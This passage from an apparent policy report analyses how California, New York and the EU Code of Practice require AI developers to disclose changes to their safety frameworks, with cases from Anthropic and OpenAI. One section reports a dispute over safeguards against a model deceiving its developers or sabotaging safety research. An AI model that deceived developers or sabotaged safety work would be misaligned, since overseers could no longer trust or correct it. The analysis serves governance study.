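| Model Report to the AI Office | By launch, and preferably two weeks earlier | By launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |

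The public lost the most between the two texts. Under the second draft, a company would have had five business days to send an updated framework to the AI Office and another 15 working days to publish it. The public would have seen the new text within about four weeks of confirmation, close to California's 30 days. The 15-day limit was one of the draft's "potential" performance indicators, so it was perhaps more a target than a firm deadline. But the draft's main text committed signatories to publishing their frameworks "at a minimum", with redactions.

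By March 2025 the drafters had made publication conditional. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required signatories to publish information about systemic risks "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation". The final chapter kept that condition and limited publication to summaries. According to the drafters' notes to the second draft, companies had already objected to publishing Model Reports, which they considered too burdensome and beyond what the AI Act requires. The notes contain no similar objection to publishing frameworks.

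The drafting notes also help explain why the Code avoids notice before a launch. Providers feared that having to submit a Model Report might imply that they needed approval before deployment. The drafters clarified that the report was due "at the time of market placement, not before". They still encouraged companies to share it two weeks early, but Measure 7.7 of the final chapter does not include that encouragement. Providers raised a similar concern about outside assessments, which they thought could lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime". Neither objection was about framework updates, but a duty to send the AI Office a framework change before acting on it would have raised the same concern about pre-approval.

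An even earlier change removed the requirement to give notice before training. According to The Decoder, the first draft would have required companies to report models with systemic risk two weeks before training began. The second draft instead required a company to estimate the computing power for a training run before starting it. If the estimate exceeded the Act's threshold, the company had to notify the AI Office within two weeks, by which time training could have begun.

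### Who has signed, and what binds the others

In September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) named 21 companies that had signed the whole Code:

- **American developers and technology companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias

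SpaceXAI, listed as xAI, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories, though the Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear.

A company that signs the Code does not necessarily have to send framework updates to the AI Office. The European Commission explains that the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk. Some smaller signatories may have no such model. The chapter also lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways, which may include exemptions from some reporting commitments.

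A provider that has not signed still has the four duties in Article 55(1) of the AI Act if its model carries systemic risk:

- to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks
- to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

None of these duties mentions a safety framework, and the only timing rule concerns incidents. If Meta removed a commitment to outside testing from a safety framework, Article 55 would not set a date by which Meta had to tell the AI Office or the public. California's 30-day rule might still require Meta to publish the change.

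Dropping the testers would still breach Article 55 if it left a systemic risk without adequate assessment or mitigation, even if the company had announced the change months in advance. The AI Office can request information from a non-signatory, but it would first need a reason to ask, and without a notice duty it may not know that the framework has changed.

The chapter states that it is a guide to demonstrating compliance with the Act and that following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider has met its legal obligations. A signatory that notifies the AI Office of a loosened framework within five business days could still breach Article 55 if the new safeguards are inadequate. A signatory that sends an adequate framework two days late misses the Code's deadline, but Article 55 contains no such deadline.

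## Which changes must be disclosed, and what the disclosure must say

The state laws cover only a "material modification" of the framework, while the EU Code covers every update. Under the state laws, a company must therefore first decide whether its change is important enough to publish.

### What makes a change material

California's law does not define the phrase, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's law does not define it either, though the state's new AI office could perhaps do so by rule.

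The developer initially decides whether a change is material. No authority reviews that decision in advance, and a company that considers a change immaterial does not have to explain why. Both statutes require a framework to describe how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, but they do not require a similar description for changes to the framework itself. A company could add one voluntarily and would then have to follow it, but it could not use its own definition to avoid the statutory duty.

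A company, or later a court, could reasonably ask any of these questions about a change:

- Does it alter what the company must or may do in some foreseeable situation?
- Does it alter the level of catastrophic risk?
- Would someone who relies on the framework consider it important?

Suppose a framework names the outside firm that tests a company's filter for dangerous biology questions, and the company switches to an equally skilled firm that it partly owns. A customer might well care about the new firm's independence, but the company could argue that the risk is the same.

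A test based only on risk would let a company avoid disclosure by concluding that the new safeguard is as good as the old one, which is the judgement outsiders would want to check. A test based on what matters to readers fits the law's purpose better. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025; AGORA database), the legislature declared an intent "to create more transparency". American securities law similarly applies the test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. But a framework's readers range from virologists to business customers, and a company may not know what matters to each of them.

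The question about obligations is the easiest to apply. A change is probably material if it allows a release that the old text forbade. A change that adds a prohibition is probably material too, because neither statute limits the disclosure duty to changes that loosen a safeguard.

A series of small changes is harder to classify. A company whose framework promises tests by four outside firms might drop one firm each quarter and call each change immaterial. The statutes do not specify a baseline for comparison, though the last version the company published and justified would be a sensible one.

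Most of these questions don't arise under the EU Code, because Measure 1.3 requires a changelog entry for "any update". Read literally, this includes correcting a typo. The company must also send every confirmed update to the AI Office, including minor edits that it lets a junior manager approve.

### Borderline cases

A raised capability threshold is the clearest case of a material change. In the earlier pathogen example, the higher threshold lets the company release models that it previously had to hold back, so the change is material under any of the three questions, even if the company calls it a clarification. A single set of revisions can also contain both clarifications and substantive changes. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes one set of revisions as "mostly clarificatory" but also acknowledges "some substantive changes" to how it defines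 a threshold for automated research.

The number of words changed in a safeguard is a poor guide to whether the change is material. Replacing "outside testers" with "qualified testers" is probably material because it would let the company use its own staff, while replacing it with "external testers" doesn't change the meaning.

A new exception can remove much of a rule's effect without changing the main rule. In 2025, for example, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to protect against. The argument that an exception is too narrow to be material is weak if the exception covers a foreseeable route to a catastrophe, such as an employee stealing a model's weights.

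If a framework already lets managers grant exceptions, granting one does not change the framework's text, so the 30-day rule does not apply. The exception may still appear in the model's transparency report, where a large developer must summarise the steps it took to meet its framework's requirements.

A change to an internal procedure that the framework never mentions usually doesn't trigger a disclosure deadline under state law. For example, if a framework promises testing by outside experts but doesn't specify how long it will last, the company could cut the testing period from three weeks to three days without breaking that promise or changing the framework's text.

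California's law requires a document that "describes" the developer's approach, which suggests a public account of its procedures and not the procedures themselves. The company has arguably still modified its framework, because its internal testing manual is a documented protocol and the law defines a framework as a set of such protocols. But on that reading, companies would have to publish every such manual. The transparency report again helps somewhat, because it must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but it need not give the number of days.

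In the EU, the same cut would require an update only if it made the framework's description inaccurate. Measure 1.3 requires signatories to keep that description up to date, but Measure 1.1 requires only a "high-level" account of most safeguards. The AI Office is more likely to learn of the shorter tests from the Model Report, which must describe the access and other resources that outside evaluators received.

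### A new interpretation of the same words

A company can also change its practice by reinterpreting an existing sentence in its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law in this way, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

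OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that this classification required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that the model lacked this ability.

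OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

If OpenAI's reading of its framework was correct all along, it had made no change to disclose under the 30-day rule. If the framework required the safeguards for every model at the High level, a sentence in a report on one model would not remove that requirement, and OpenAI would have broken its framework. Either way, the main dispute is about whether OpenAI followed its framework, and the disclosure rule adds little to it.

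The rule would matter more if a company formally adopted a new interpretation of its framework for all future models. That would arguably change the framework in substance, and the change would be material if it determined whether safeguards applied. A note in one model's safety report would tell the public about the new interpretation, but the company would not have published a modified framework with a justification.

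The safer course is to put the interpretation in the framework. Anthropic did this with its voluntary policy in July 2026. The company had discussed whether its threshold for automated AI research would be crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing but still much faster than it would have been without AI tools. It decided the threshold would not be crossed, revised the text, and explained the decision in the changelog.

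The EU Code does not expressly treat a new interpretation as an update. But Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, and to provide this information if the AI Office asks. A decision that a group of safeguards does not apply to a new model would probably count as a key decision, so the AI Office could reconstruct the change later if it knew to ask.

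### Why New York's wording may produce more disclosures

New York's requirement that a framework describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject could make more operational changes subject to the 30-day rule. A California framework might state only that independent experts test safeguards before release. A New York framework might also have to state how many firms take part, how long they test and what access they receive. If the company later shortened the tests, it would have to revise its New York framework but could leave its California framework unchanged.

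The two states require frameworks to cover the same subjects but word the requirement differently, so Morrison Foerster's description of the frameworks as "identical" is true only of the subjects. How much the wording matters depends on what "in detail" means, which section 1421 does not define. A developer could describe in detail who makes a decision without giving any numbers. A more detailed framework would also have more changes to its text, but those changes would not all necessarily be material.

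OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses for California's law, provides that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". If OpenAI stopped consulting them, that sentence would still be accurate and the company would not need to modify it. The sentence may be enough to describe an "approach" to using third parties, but it is less clear that it describes in detail how OpenAI uses them.

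A company that publishes one framework for both states would have to meet New York's standard in that document. California's rule would then also apply to the added detail, because the document would be the company's framework there too. The company could avoid this by publishing separate frameworks.

### Statutory frameworks and voluntary policies

Several developers published safety policies before any law required them. At least two have since written a separate document for legal compliance, and that choice affects which changes they must disclose.

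Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework for that law and other regulatory requirements, and that the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy". The policy makes the same division and leaves SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk to "separate compliance frameworks".

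OpenAI made a similar choice on 28 May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI identifies this document as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and said the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

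It is not established which documents Google, Meta and SpaceXAI use as their frameworks under SB 53. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but that does not show that Google relies on it for SB 53. A company's best-known safety policy may not be its statutory framework, as the examples of Anthropic and OpenAI show.

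The separation between a company's voluntary policy and its statutory framework matters most when the company loosens the voluntary policy. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a commitment to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Under SB 53, that revision started a disclosure deadline only if it also changed Anthropic's statutory framework. When Anthropic welcomed the law, it said the law ensured that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", but that protection covers only commitments in the statutory framework. For other commitments, the public depends on the company's own promises, such as Anthropic's promise to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

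The attorney general could challenge the separation in some cases. OpenAI's governance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions, and it describes OpenAI's practices as those set out in the two documents together. A change to that appendix might therefore count as a change to the statutory framework. The attorney general could also argue more broadly that any documented protocol for managing catastrophic risk meets the legal definition, whatever the company calls it. This argument is less convincing because the law requires "a" framework and both companies have clearly identified theirs.

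The ban on misleading statements is a firmer limit. It covers statements about a developer's "management of catastrophic risk" as well as its compliance with a framework. A company that secretly stopped following its voluntary policy while still advertising it could break this rule. The rule discourages a company from leaving an outdated promise on its website, but it does not require the company to explain itself when it withdraws the promise.

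A company that keeps everything in one document gives up this flexibility. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template framework that marks which passages derive from SB 53, which from the EU Code and which from neither. If a company adopted such a document as its California framework, it would have to comply with the optional passages too, and to publish and justify any material change to them. Some companies may therefore prefer two documents. Separate documents also let a company use definitions in its own policy that differ from the statutory ones.

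### Justifications and changelogs

The state laws and the EU Code both require a reason for a change, but the Code requires more information about the change itself.

| Content | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Framework text | Whole modified text for the public, subject to redactions | Whole updated text for the AI Office, without redactions |
| What changed | Not expressly required | Required in the changelog |
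| Reason | Justification for the modification | Required in the changelog |
| Version number | Not required | Required |
| Date | Not required | Date of change |

The statutes set no standard for a justification. A company that dropped its outside testers could justify the change with a page comparing the results of internal and external tests, or with a sentence about keeping up with best practice. The duty arguably includes some description of what changed, because it would be hard to justify a modification without identifying it. But even an informative sentence may omit the main point. In one changelog entry in its policy, Anthropic explains that it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers must compare the two versions to find out whether the threshold rose or fell.

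The ban on misleading statements also applies to justifications. If the company said it had dropped outside testers because its own tests were more reliable, when the real reason was to release a model sooner, the justification could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The missing date makes the 30-day rule difficult to check. Suppose a new framework appears on a company's website on 29 March. A reader cannot tell whether the company adopted it on 1 March, which would meet the deadline, or in January, which would not. The reader also cannot tell whether the company released a model under the new text before publishing it. The EU changelog does provide a date, although an ambiguous one.

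Companies can disclose more than the states require. Anthropic prints an effective date on the cover of its voluntary policy. In its governance framework, OpenAI promises a changelog that gives the changes and justifications for "material updates", a phrase the framework does not define. California law requires OpenAI to keep that promise because it is part of the company's statutory framework, but the promise does not cover the date a change takes effect.

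### What a company may redact

California and New York allow the same redactions in the justification as in the published framework, because the redaction rule applies to all documents that a developer publishes under the section. A company could therefore disclose that it had changed a biological threshold but redact the laboratory tasks that define it. The need to redact does not extend the 30-day deadline.

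The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves a record of old versions, but only of the passages it redacted. The section does not require the developer to send the redacted text to any authority, so the attorney general would have to seek it in an investigation.

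Companies must explain only what they redact, which gives them a reason to write in general terms instead. A company that publishes "two outside firms test each model for [redacted] days" must explain the redaction, while one that publishes "we use outside testing where appropriate" has nothing to explain and can later change the number of days without modifying the text. New York's requirement of detail limits general wording more than California's law does.

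In the EU, the AI Office sees the whole text of a signatory's framework, so the signatory cannot hide a changed threshold from it. But if the signatory publishes a summary, Measure 10.2 does not require it to mark or explain what it left out.

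## What a developer may do before a change is disclosed

A company can loosen its safety framework, release a model under the looser version two days later, and disclose the change to the public four weeks after the release without missing a deadline set by California, New York or the EU Code.

### A loosening and a launch in the same week

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 the company in the earlier example approves a new version of its framework that lets its own staff, rather than outside testers, test the model's biology filter. The change takes effect immediately, and on Wednesday 3 March the company releases a new model that no outsider has tested.

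The company then has until Monday 8 March to give the AI Office access to the update. Under the California and New York laws, it has until Wednesday 31 March to publish the new text and a justification. The AI Office may therefore receive the update five days after the release, and the public may first see it 28 days after the release.

These dates rest on several assumptions:

- The company is a large frontier developer under both state laws, has signed the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter, and releases the model in all three places on the same day.
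- It changes the frameworks it uses for legal compliance, and not only a voluntary policy.
- The change is material, the new text binds the company from the day of approval, and the 30 days run from that day too.
- The EU Code's two-week deadline for confirming a framework before a launch does not cover updates.

The EU Code also limits what the company can change. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires a signatory that evaluates a model without independent outsiders to show in its Model Report that it meets one of two conditions, so the example assumes that the company meets one. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, but it makes that determination itself, using criteria in a framework it can revise. The two state laws have no comparable test for acceptable risk.

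If the two-week deadline covers updates, the company cannot launch in Europe until Monday 15 March. It could still release the model in the United States on 3 March, because the Code's deadline applies only to the European market. To launch everywhere on 3 March, it would have to approve the change by 17 February.

| | Deadline does not cover updates | Deadline covers updates, and the company delays its European launch | Deadline covers updates, and the company approves the change earlier |
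|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1 March | 1 March | 17 February |
| American launch | 3 March | 3 March | 3 March |
| European launch | 3 March | 15 March | 3 March |
| AI Office has the update by | 8 March | 8 March | 24 February |
| Public has the new text by | 31 March | 31 March | 19 March |

If the deadline covers updates, the AI Office receives the new text at least a week before the European launch. Even then, the public may not see it until 16 days after the launch.

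### What the transparency report would reveal

The public does get one document on 3 March, the developer's transparency report. Under the California Business and Professions Code, a large developer must use this report to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements. New York requires the same summaries. Neither state requires the report to mention that the developer changed the framework two days earlier.

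In this example, the company would still have to disclose in the report that no outside evaluators took part, while the framework on its website still contained a promise of outside testing. A careful reader who noticed the discrepancy could not tell whether the company had changed its framework or broken it, but would know to ask.

A raised threshold would be harder to spot. If the company had instead raised its biology threshold on 1 March, it could truthfully report two days later that the new model fell below the threshold. Readers would have no reason to suspect that the threshold had changed unless the report described it, and a duty to summarise the assessment does not clearly require the company to describe it.

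If the company loosened its rules for retesting a model that customers already use, it would not have to publish a report. When a report is due, the company can include it in a system card, a longer technical document that developers often publish with a model. A line about outside evaluators is easy to miss there.

The AI Office would learn more on 3 March, the day of release. The company could delay its full Model Report until 24 March, but the interim report due that day would have to describe how the company decided to proceed, and whether and how independent evaluators influenced the decision. The AI Office could therefore learn that independent evaluators had no role, and ask about the framework before the update was due.

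### Whether leaving the old framework online is misleading

For most of March, the company's website may contain a promise the company no longer keeps. Whether that breaks the states' ban on misleading statements depends partly on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The company's best defence is that it made the statement when it first posted the old framework, and it was true then. If the old page became unlawful as soon as the framework changed, almost any company that used the 30 days it has to publish the new text would break the law.

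However, a company arguably keeps making a statement for as long as it leaves the statement on its website. The 30-day rule gives the company time to publish the new text, but does not expressly allow it to keep presenting the old text as current. Adding a line that a revision is under way would take minutes and reveal nothing sensitive. A prosecutor could argue that a company did not act reasonably if it knew customers were relying on the old promise and left it up without such a note.

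The defence probably works for a page that the company leaves alone until 31 March. It is much weaker for anything the company writes after 1 March. If the transparency report linked to the old page as the framework used to assess the new model, the company would be making a new statement that it knew to be false. The same would apply if it added a "last reviewed" date of 15 March to the old text.

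The prohibition matters most for the raised threshold. A report that the model "falls below our biology threshold" would be true under the new text, but readers would naturally check it against the old text on the website and conclude that the model was safer than it was. That is arguably misleading, and the company would have difficulty invoking the good-faith exception because it knew which text readers could see. It could avoid the problem by describing the new threshold in the report, which would disclose the change early, or by not mentioning thresholds, as long as its summary of the assessment was still adequate.

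### Internal use, a reversal and repeated changes

The public has fewer ways to notice a change that affects only internal use. Suppose that on 1 March the company stops requiring staff to review code that an unreleased model writes for the company's own research. The deadlines of 8 March and 31 March still apply, but the company publishes no transparency report because it has not deployed the model.

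California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. According to the law firm Goodwin, the office must restrict access to people who need to know. If the company sent its last summary in late February, the next might not arrive until late May, long after the new framework was public. Even an earlier summary might not mention the change, because it covers risk assessments, not revisions to the framework. Section 1421 of New York's law has no such requirement.

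The EU Code's rule on acceptable risk covers a company's own use of a model as well as its release, so the company would have to judge the risk acceptable before relying on the unreviewed code. It would not have to send the AI Office a Model Report until it put the model on the market, so the report could arrive many months after the change. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models.

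A company might also reverse a change before it has to disclose it. Suppose the company releases the untested model on 3 March as before, then restores the outside-testing rule on 20 March. Read literally, the state laws still require it to publish the loosened text by 31 March and the restored text by 19 April. But if a court decided that the company had nothing left to publish, the public might never see the text that allowed the release.

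The restored rule might not affect the released model either, because a rule that forbids *releasing* a model before outside testing does not clearly require a company to withdraw one already released. If the company had made the model's weights available for download, it could not recall the copies, so a change that lasted 19 days could have a permanent effect. The AI Office would at least have a record of both updates, because the Code requires the company to send it each one with a dated changelog.

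A company that keeps changing its framework can prevent the public from ever having the current version. For example, it could change the framework on 1 March, 26 March and 20 April, and publish each version on the last permitted day.

| Version adopted | Version published | What has happened by the publication date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 31 March | The company replaced this version five days earlier |
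| 26 March | 25 April | The company replaced this version five days earlier |
| 20 April | 20 May | This version is current unless the company has changed it again |

From 1 March until at least 20 May, the website never shows the rules in force. Making another change does not give the company extra time, because each version has its own 30-day deadline. Few companies are likely to revise a framework this often, but the state laws set no minimum period between changes. The AI Office would receive each version only about a week after the change.

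### The same loosening with 30 days' notice

Suppose the states required a company to publish a modified framework and its justification 30 days *before* the change took effect. If the company approved and published the new text on 1 March, it could not rely on that text until 31 March.

| | Current state rules | 30 days' prior notice |
|---|---|---|
| New text takes effect | 1 March | 31 March |
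| What the public can read on 3 March | The old text | The old text and the pending change |
| Release on 3 March without outside testing | Lawful | Breaks the framework |
| Release on 3 March after outside testing | Lawful | Lawful |
| Release on 31 March without outside testing | Lawful | Lawful |
| Adopting the change despite objections | Lawful | Lawful |

A notice rule would leave the final decision with the company and would not require it to answer objections. A company that planned ahead would not have to delay its launch. If it published the change on Monday 1 February, the new text would take effect on 3 March, the day of the planned release.

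The main difference is who could object in time, since under the current rules the only people certain to know of the loosening before the release are inside the company. According to Goodwin, SB 53 protects covered employees who tell the attorney general about a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who thinks a lawful loosening is merely unwise has less protection. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, but they only have to update the employee monthly, which is too slow for a release two days away.

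If the company gave notice before the release, the firms that used to test the filter could explain what internal staff are likely to miss. Business customers could delay adopting the model or ask for outside testing in their contracts. The attorney general and the AI Office could ask what evidence supports the change. The company could still drop the change, hire outside testers for this model or postpone the launch. After the release, the same objections could affect future models and perhaps lead the company to restrict this one, but they could not undo any harm it had already caused.

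If developers had to give notice before a change took effect, a company that reconsidered within 30 days would withdraw the pending text before releasing anything under it. A company that made repeated changes would have to publish each one before following it, so the public could always read the current rules. The gain would be larger for internal use, where no transparency report serves as a partial substitute.

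In May 2025, Anthropic's narrowing of a security standard shortly before a model release drew a response from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), an online thread he had started the year before, he wrote that a large part of the point of a safety policy is that people can comment in advance and press for a better one. If a company changes the policy at the last minute, they may not have time to understand the change and respond "before it is too late". He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes weaken a policy just as it comes to apply, but said others should consider this somewhat bad by default, especially without a good explanation.

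Owen Cotton-Barratt defended late changes in the same thread. He argued that a company may understand a risk better as the key moment approaches, and may honestly conclude that a lower bar is enough. He acknowledged that outsiders would struggle to tell an honest judgement from a biased one. After Greenblatt replied, Cotton-Barratt suggested that voluntary policies might set a public comment period before a change, and thought even a short one could help.

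Cotton-Barratt's defence relied partly on the policies being voluntary at the time. He argued that in a voluntary system each company judges for itself what is safe, and critics should not act as though a stricter system were already in place. SB 53 has since made compliance with a framework a legal duty, which weakens this part of his defence. His point about learning more as a release approaches still applies.

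Some evidence suggests that 30 days would be long enough for useful comment. Anthropic released its rewritten voluntary policy on 24 February 2026. By 17 March, Williams and Freund had published a detailed assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their first reaction was "rather negative", but they became more positive after studying the document more closely. A notice period would therefore need to give commenters time to reconsider their first reactions. But a small change by a less prominent company might attract no such study. Greenblatt noted that his own criticism took a lot of time, and that he had left other concerns unpublished for that reason.

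### The case for disclosing changes afterwards

Later disclosure lets a company act quickly, respond to incidents and protect sensitive information, and it avoids locking in rules that turn out to be wrong. The first three arguments below come from analysis of how the rules would work, while named proponents have made the last one.

The need for speed is a good reason to let a company tighten its framework at once, but not to let it loosen the framework at once, so a notice rule could exempt changes that only add protection. But some changes tighten one safeguard and loosen another. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights may have led it to neglect less glamorous security work that would help against many threats. A company that moved staff from protecting weights to this other work would weaken one safeguard and strengthen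 others. Under a notice rule, it could strengthen the others immediately but would have to keep the old safeguard for 30 days, which could be difficult if both needed the same people.

Incidents usually call for tighter rules, but some may call for looser ones. For example, a monitoring tool might turn out to leak users' private conversations, and the company might need to switch it off even though its framework requires the tool. A notice rule would need an emergency exception for such cases. The rule could require the company to publish the change immediately and let the exception expire after a few weeks unless the company gave ordinary notice. Without limits like these, a company could describe a commercial deadline as an emergency.

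Confidentiality is a weaker objection to prior notice, because the current laws already require publication within 30 days. Prior notice would require publication sooner, and the company could still redact sensitive details. Announcing that a security measure was about to end might help attackers plan, but the measure would still be in place when they learned of it. Competitors might also infer that a launch was near. If either risk were serious, the company could give the full text to an authority in confidence and publish a redacted version.

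The argument about locking in rules applies directly to loosening a framework. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues that a rigid commitment can force a company to spend effort on the wrong thing if it predicted the future incorrectly. Williams and Freund also think safety frameworks must evolve as capabilities and risks grow, and that the industry should not settle on one approach too soon. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* similarly argues that transparency laws can standardise good practices "without setting them in stone".

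None of these authors was arguing against a notice period, and a 30-day wait would delay a revision without preventing it. Karnofsky first pushed for the rewrite in February 2025, and Anthropic released it a year later, so another month would have made little difference. He also wants "some friction" in revising the policy, and scrutiny of whether each change is good on its merits. A notice period would allow that scrutiny before a change took effect. But he objects to treating every loosening as wrong in itself, a reaction that public comment periods could encourage.

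The burden would be greater for a company that discovered a badly drawn threshold just before a launch. It would have to meet the old standard or wait 30 days while competitors released their models. The delay might be unnecessary if the company was right about the threshold. But just before a launch is also when a company has the strongest commercial reason to persuade itself that a lower standard is safe, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has done that or found a real error.

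A notice rule would also burden companies more than California's legislature seems to have intended. In an analysis, the California Assembly's privacy committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A notice rule could postpone a launch, which is more demanding than only requiring an explanation afterwards. Such a rule would not be entirely new, though, because SB 53 already forbids a developer to deploy a new model before publishing its transparency report.

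Having to disclose a change later may be enough to discourage some bad ones. Karnofsky writes that when Anthropic considered changing its safeguards against misuse, staff often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. He thinks this pressure helped the company avoid changes that would increase risk, while leaving it free to change safeguards that no longer made sense. This is one employee's account of his own company, and the report was voluntary. The pressure is also likely to be weaker at a company that cares less about its reputation for safety.

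The most serious objection to prior notice may be that it would lead companies to write vaguer frameworks. The current rules already encourage vague wording, and a company that had to wait 30 days to loosen a specific promise would have more reason to avoid making one. Exempting changes that tighten a framework would not solve this, because a company might still hesitate to add a specific safeguard if it could not remove it quickly. A notice rule would therefore work better alongside a requirement like New York's that frameworks be detailed.

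## How developers have disclosed framework changes in practice

As of early December 2026, there is no known case in which outsiders could confirm that a developer met or missed SB 53's 30-day deadline. The best-documented revisions are to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company seems to publish each version on the day it takes effect. But that policy is voluntary, and much less is known about changes to the frameworks that developers use to comply with the law.

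### What developers promise about their own changes

Anthropic has made the most specific promise about timing, but has since weakened it. In the first version of its policy, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised to include any updates in the document "before they are implemented". In version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, it promised to update the public version "before any changes take effect". Version 2.1 very likely contained the same promise, because Anthropic describes version 2.2 as a minor revision that amended a footnote.

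Since version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic has promised only to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version as of mid-November, keeps this wording. The old wording committed Anthropic to publishing a change before acting on it, even if only an hour before, but now it can do both at the same time. The changelog entry for version 3.0 describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a post about the reasons for it, but doesn't mention this difference, so a reader would have to compare the two clauses to notice.

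Anthropic's approval procedure has changed less. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy. Anthropic keeps a changelog, but the amendment clause does not require it to disclose when the board approved a change or to wait after approval before the change takes effect.

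The early versions also described when Anthropic might loosen its rules. In 2023, Anthropic could imagine loosening them substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would then have consulted governments and explained its case publicly as far as possible. By version 2.2, Anthropic might loosen its rules if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Neither clause required Anthropic to wait for a set period before loosening the rules.

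Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had one exception to the rule that changes be published before they take effect. If a passage was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the interpretation of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer and try to clarify the text in the next update. A new interpretation could therefore take effect before the public text changed.

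Anthropic had already done something similar under the first version of its policy. In October 2024, it acknowledged that it had replaced some of the autonomy tests the policy specified without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. It considered the new tests stronger.

It is unclear whether Anthropic makes any of these promises about its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it uses for SB 53. When Anthropic announced that framework in December 2025, it described the risks covered, capability tiers, protection of model weights and incident response, but not how it would amend the document. The promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy covers only changes to that policy. Readers could easily assume that it also covers the framework, because Anthropic (2026) presents both documents under one heading on a page about its voluntary commitments.

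OpenAI has promised more about what it will disclose than about when. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which it now uses for SB 53, provides for a changelog of material updates with justifications. A company can keep such a changelog whether it publishes a change before or after acting on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that may review or oversee the company's decisions about models. This description does not establish who approves amendments to either of OpenAI's frameworks.

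Less is known about the amendment procedures of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve developers' policies, notes that companies may update their policies as they learn more about AI risks and refine their tests. That statement does not specify who must approve an update or when the public sees it.

### Revisions before SB 53 applied

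Three revisions from 2025 have reasonably clear dates. All three came before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 that September, so the 30-day rule didn't apply to them. Neither company has given an approval date.

| Revision | Date on the document | Publication | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.1 | Effective 31 March 2025 | Same day, by Anthropic's dating | Adds a weapons threshold and drops a commitment to define future tests early |
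| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Last updated 15 April 2025 | By 16 April 2025 | Drops mass manipulation as a critical risk and adds reports on safeguards |
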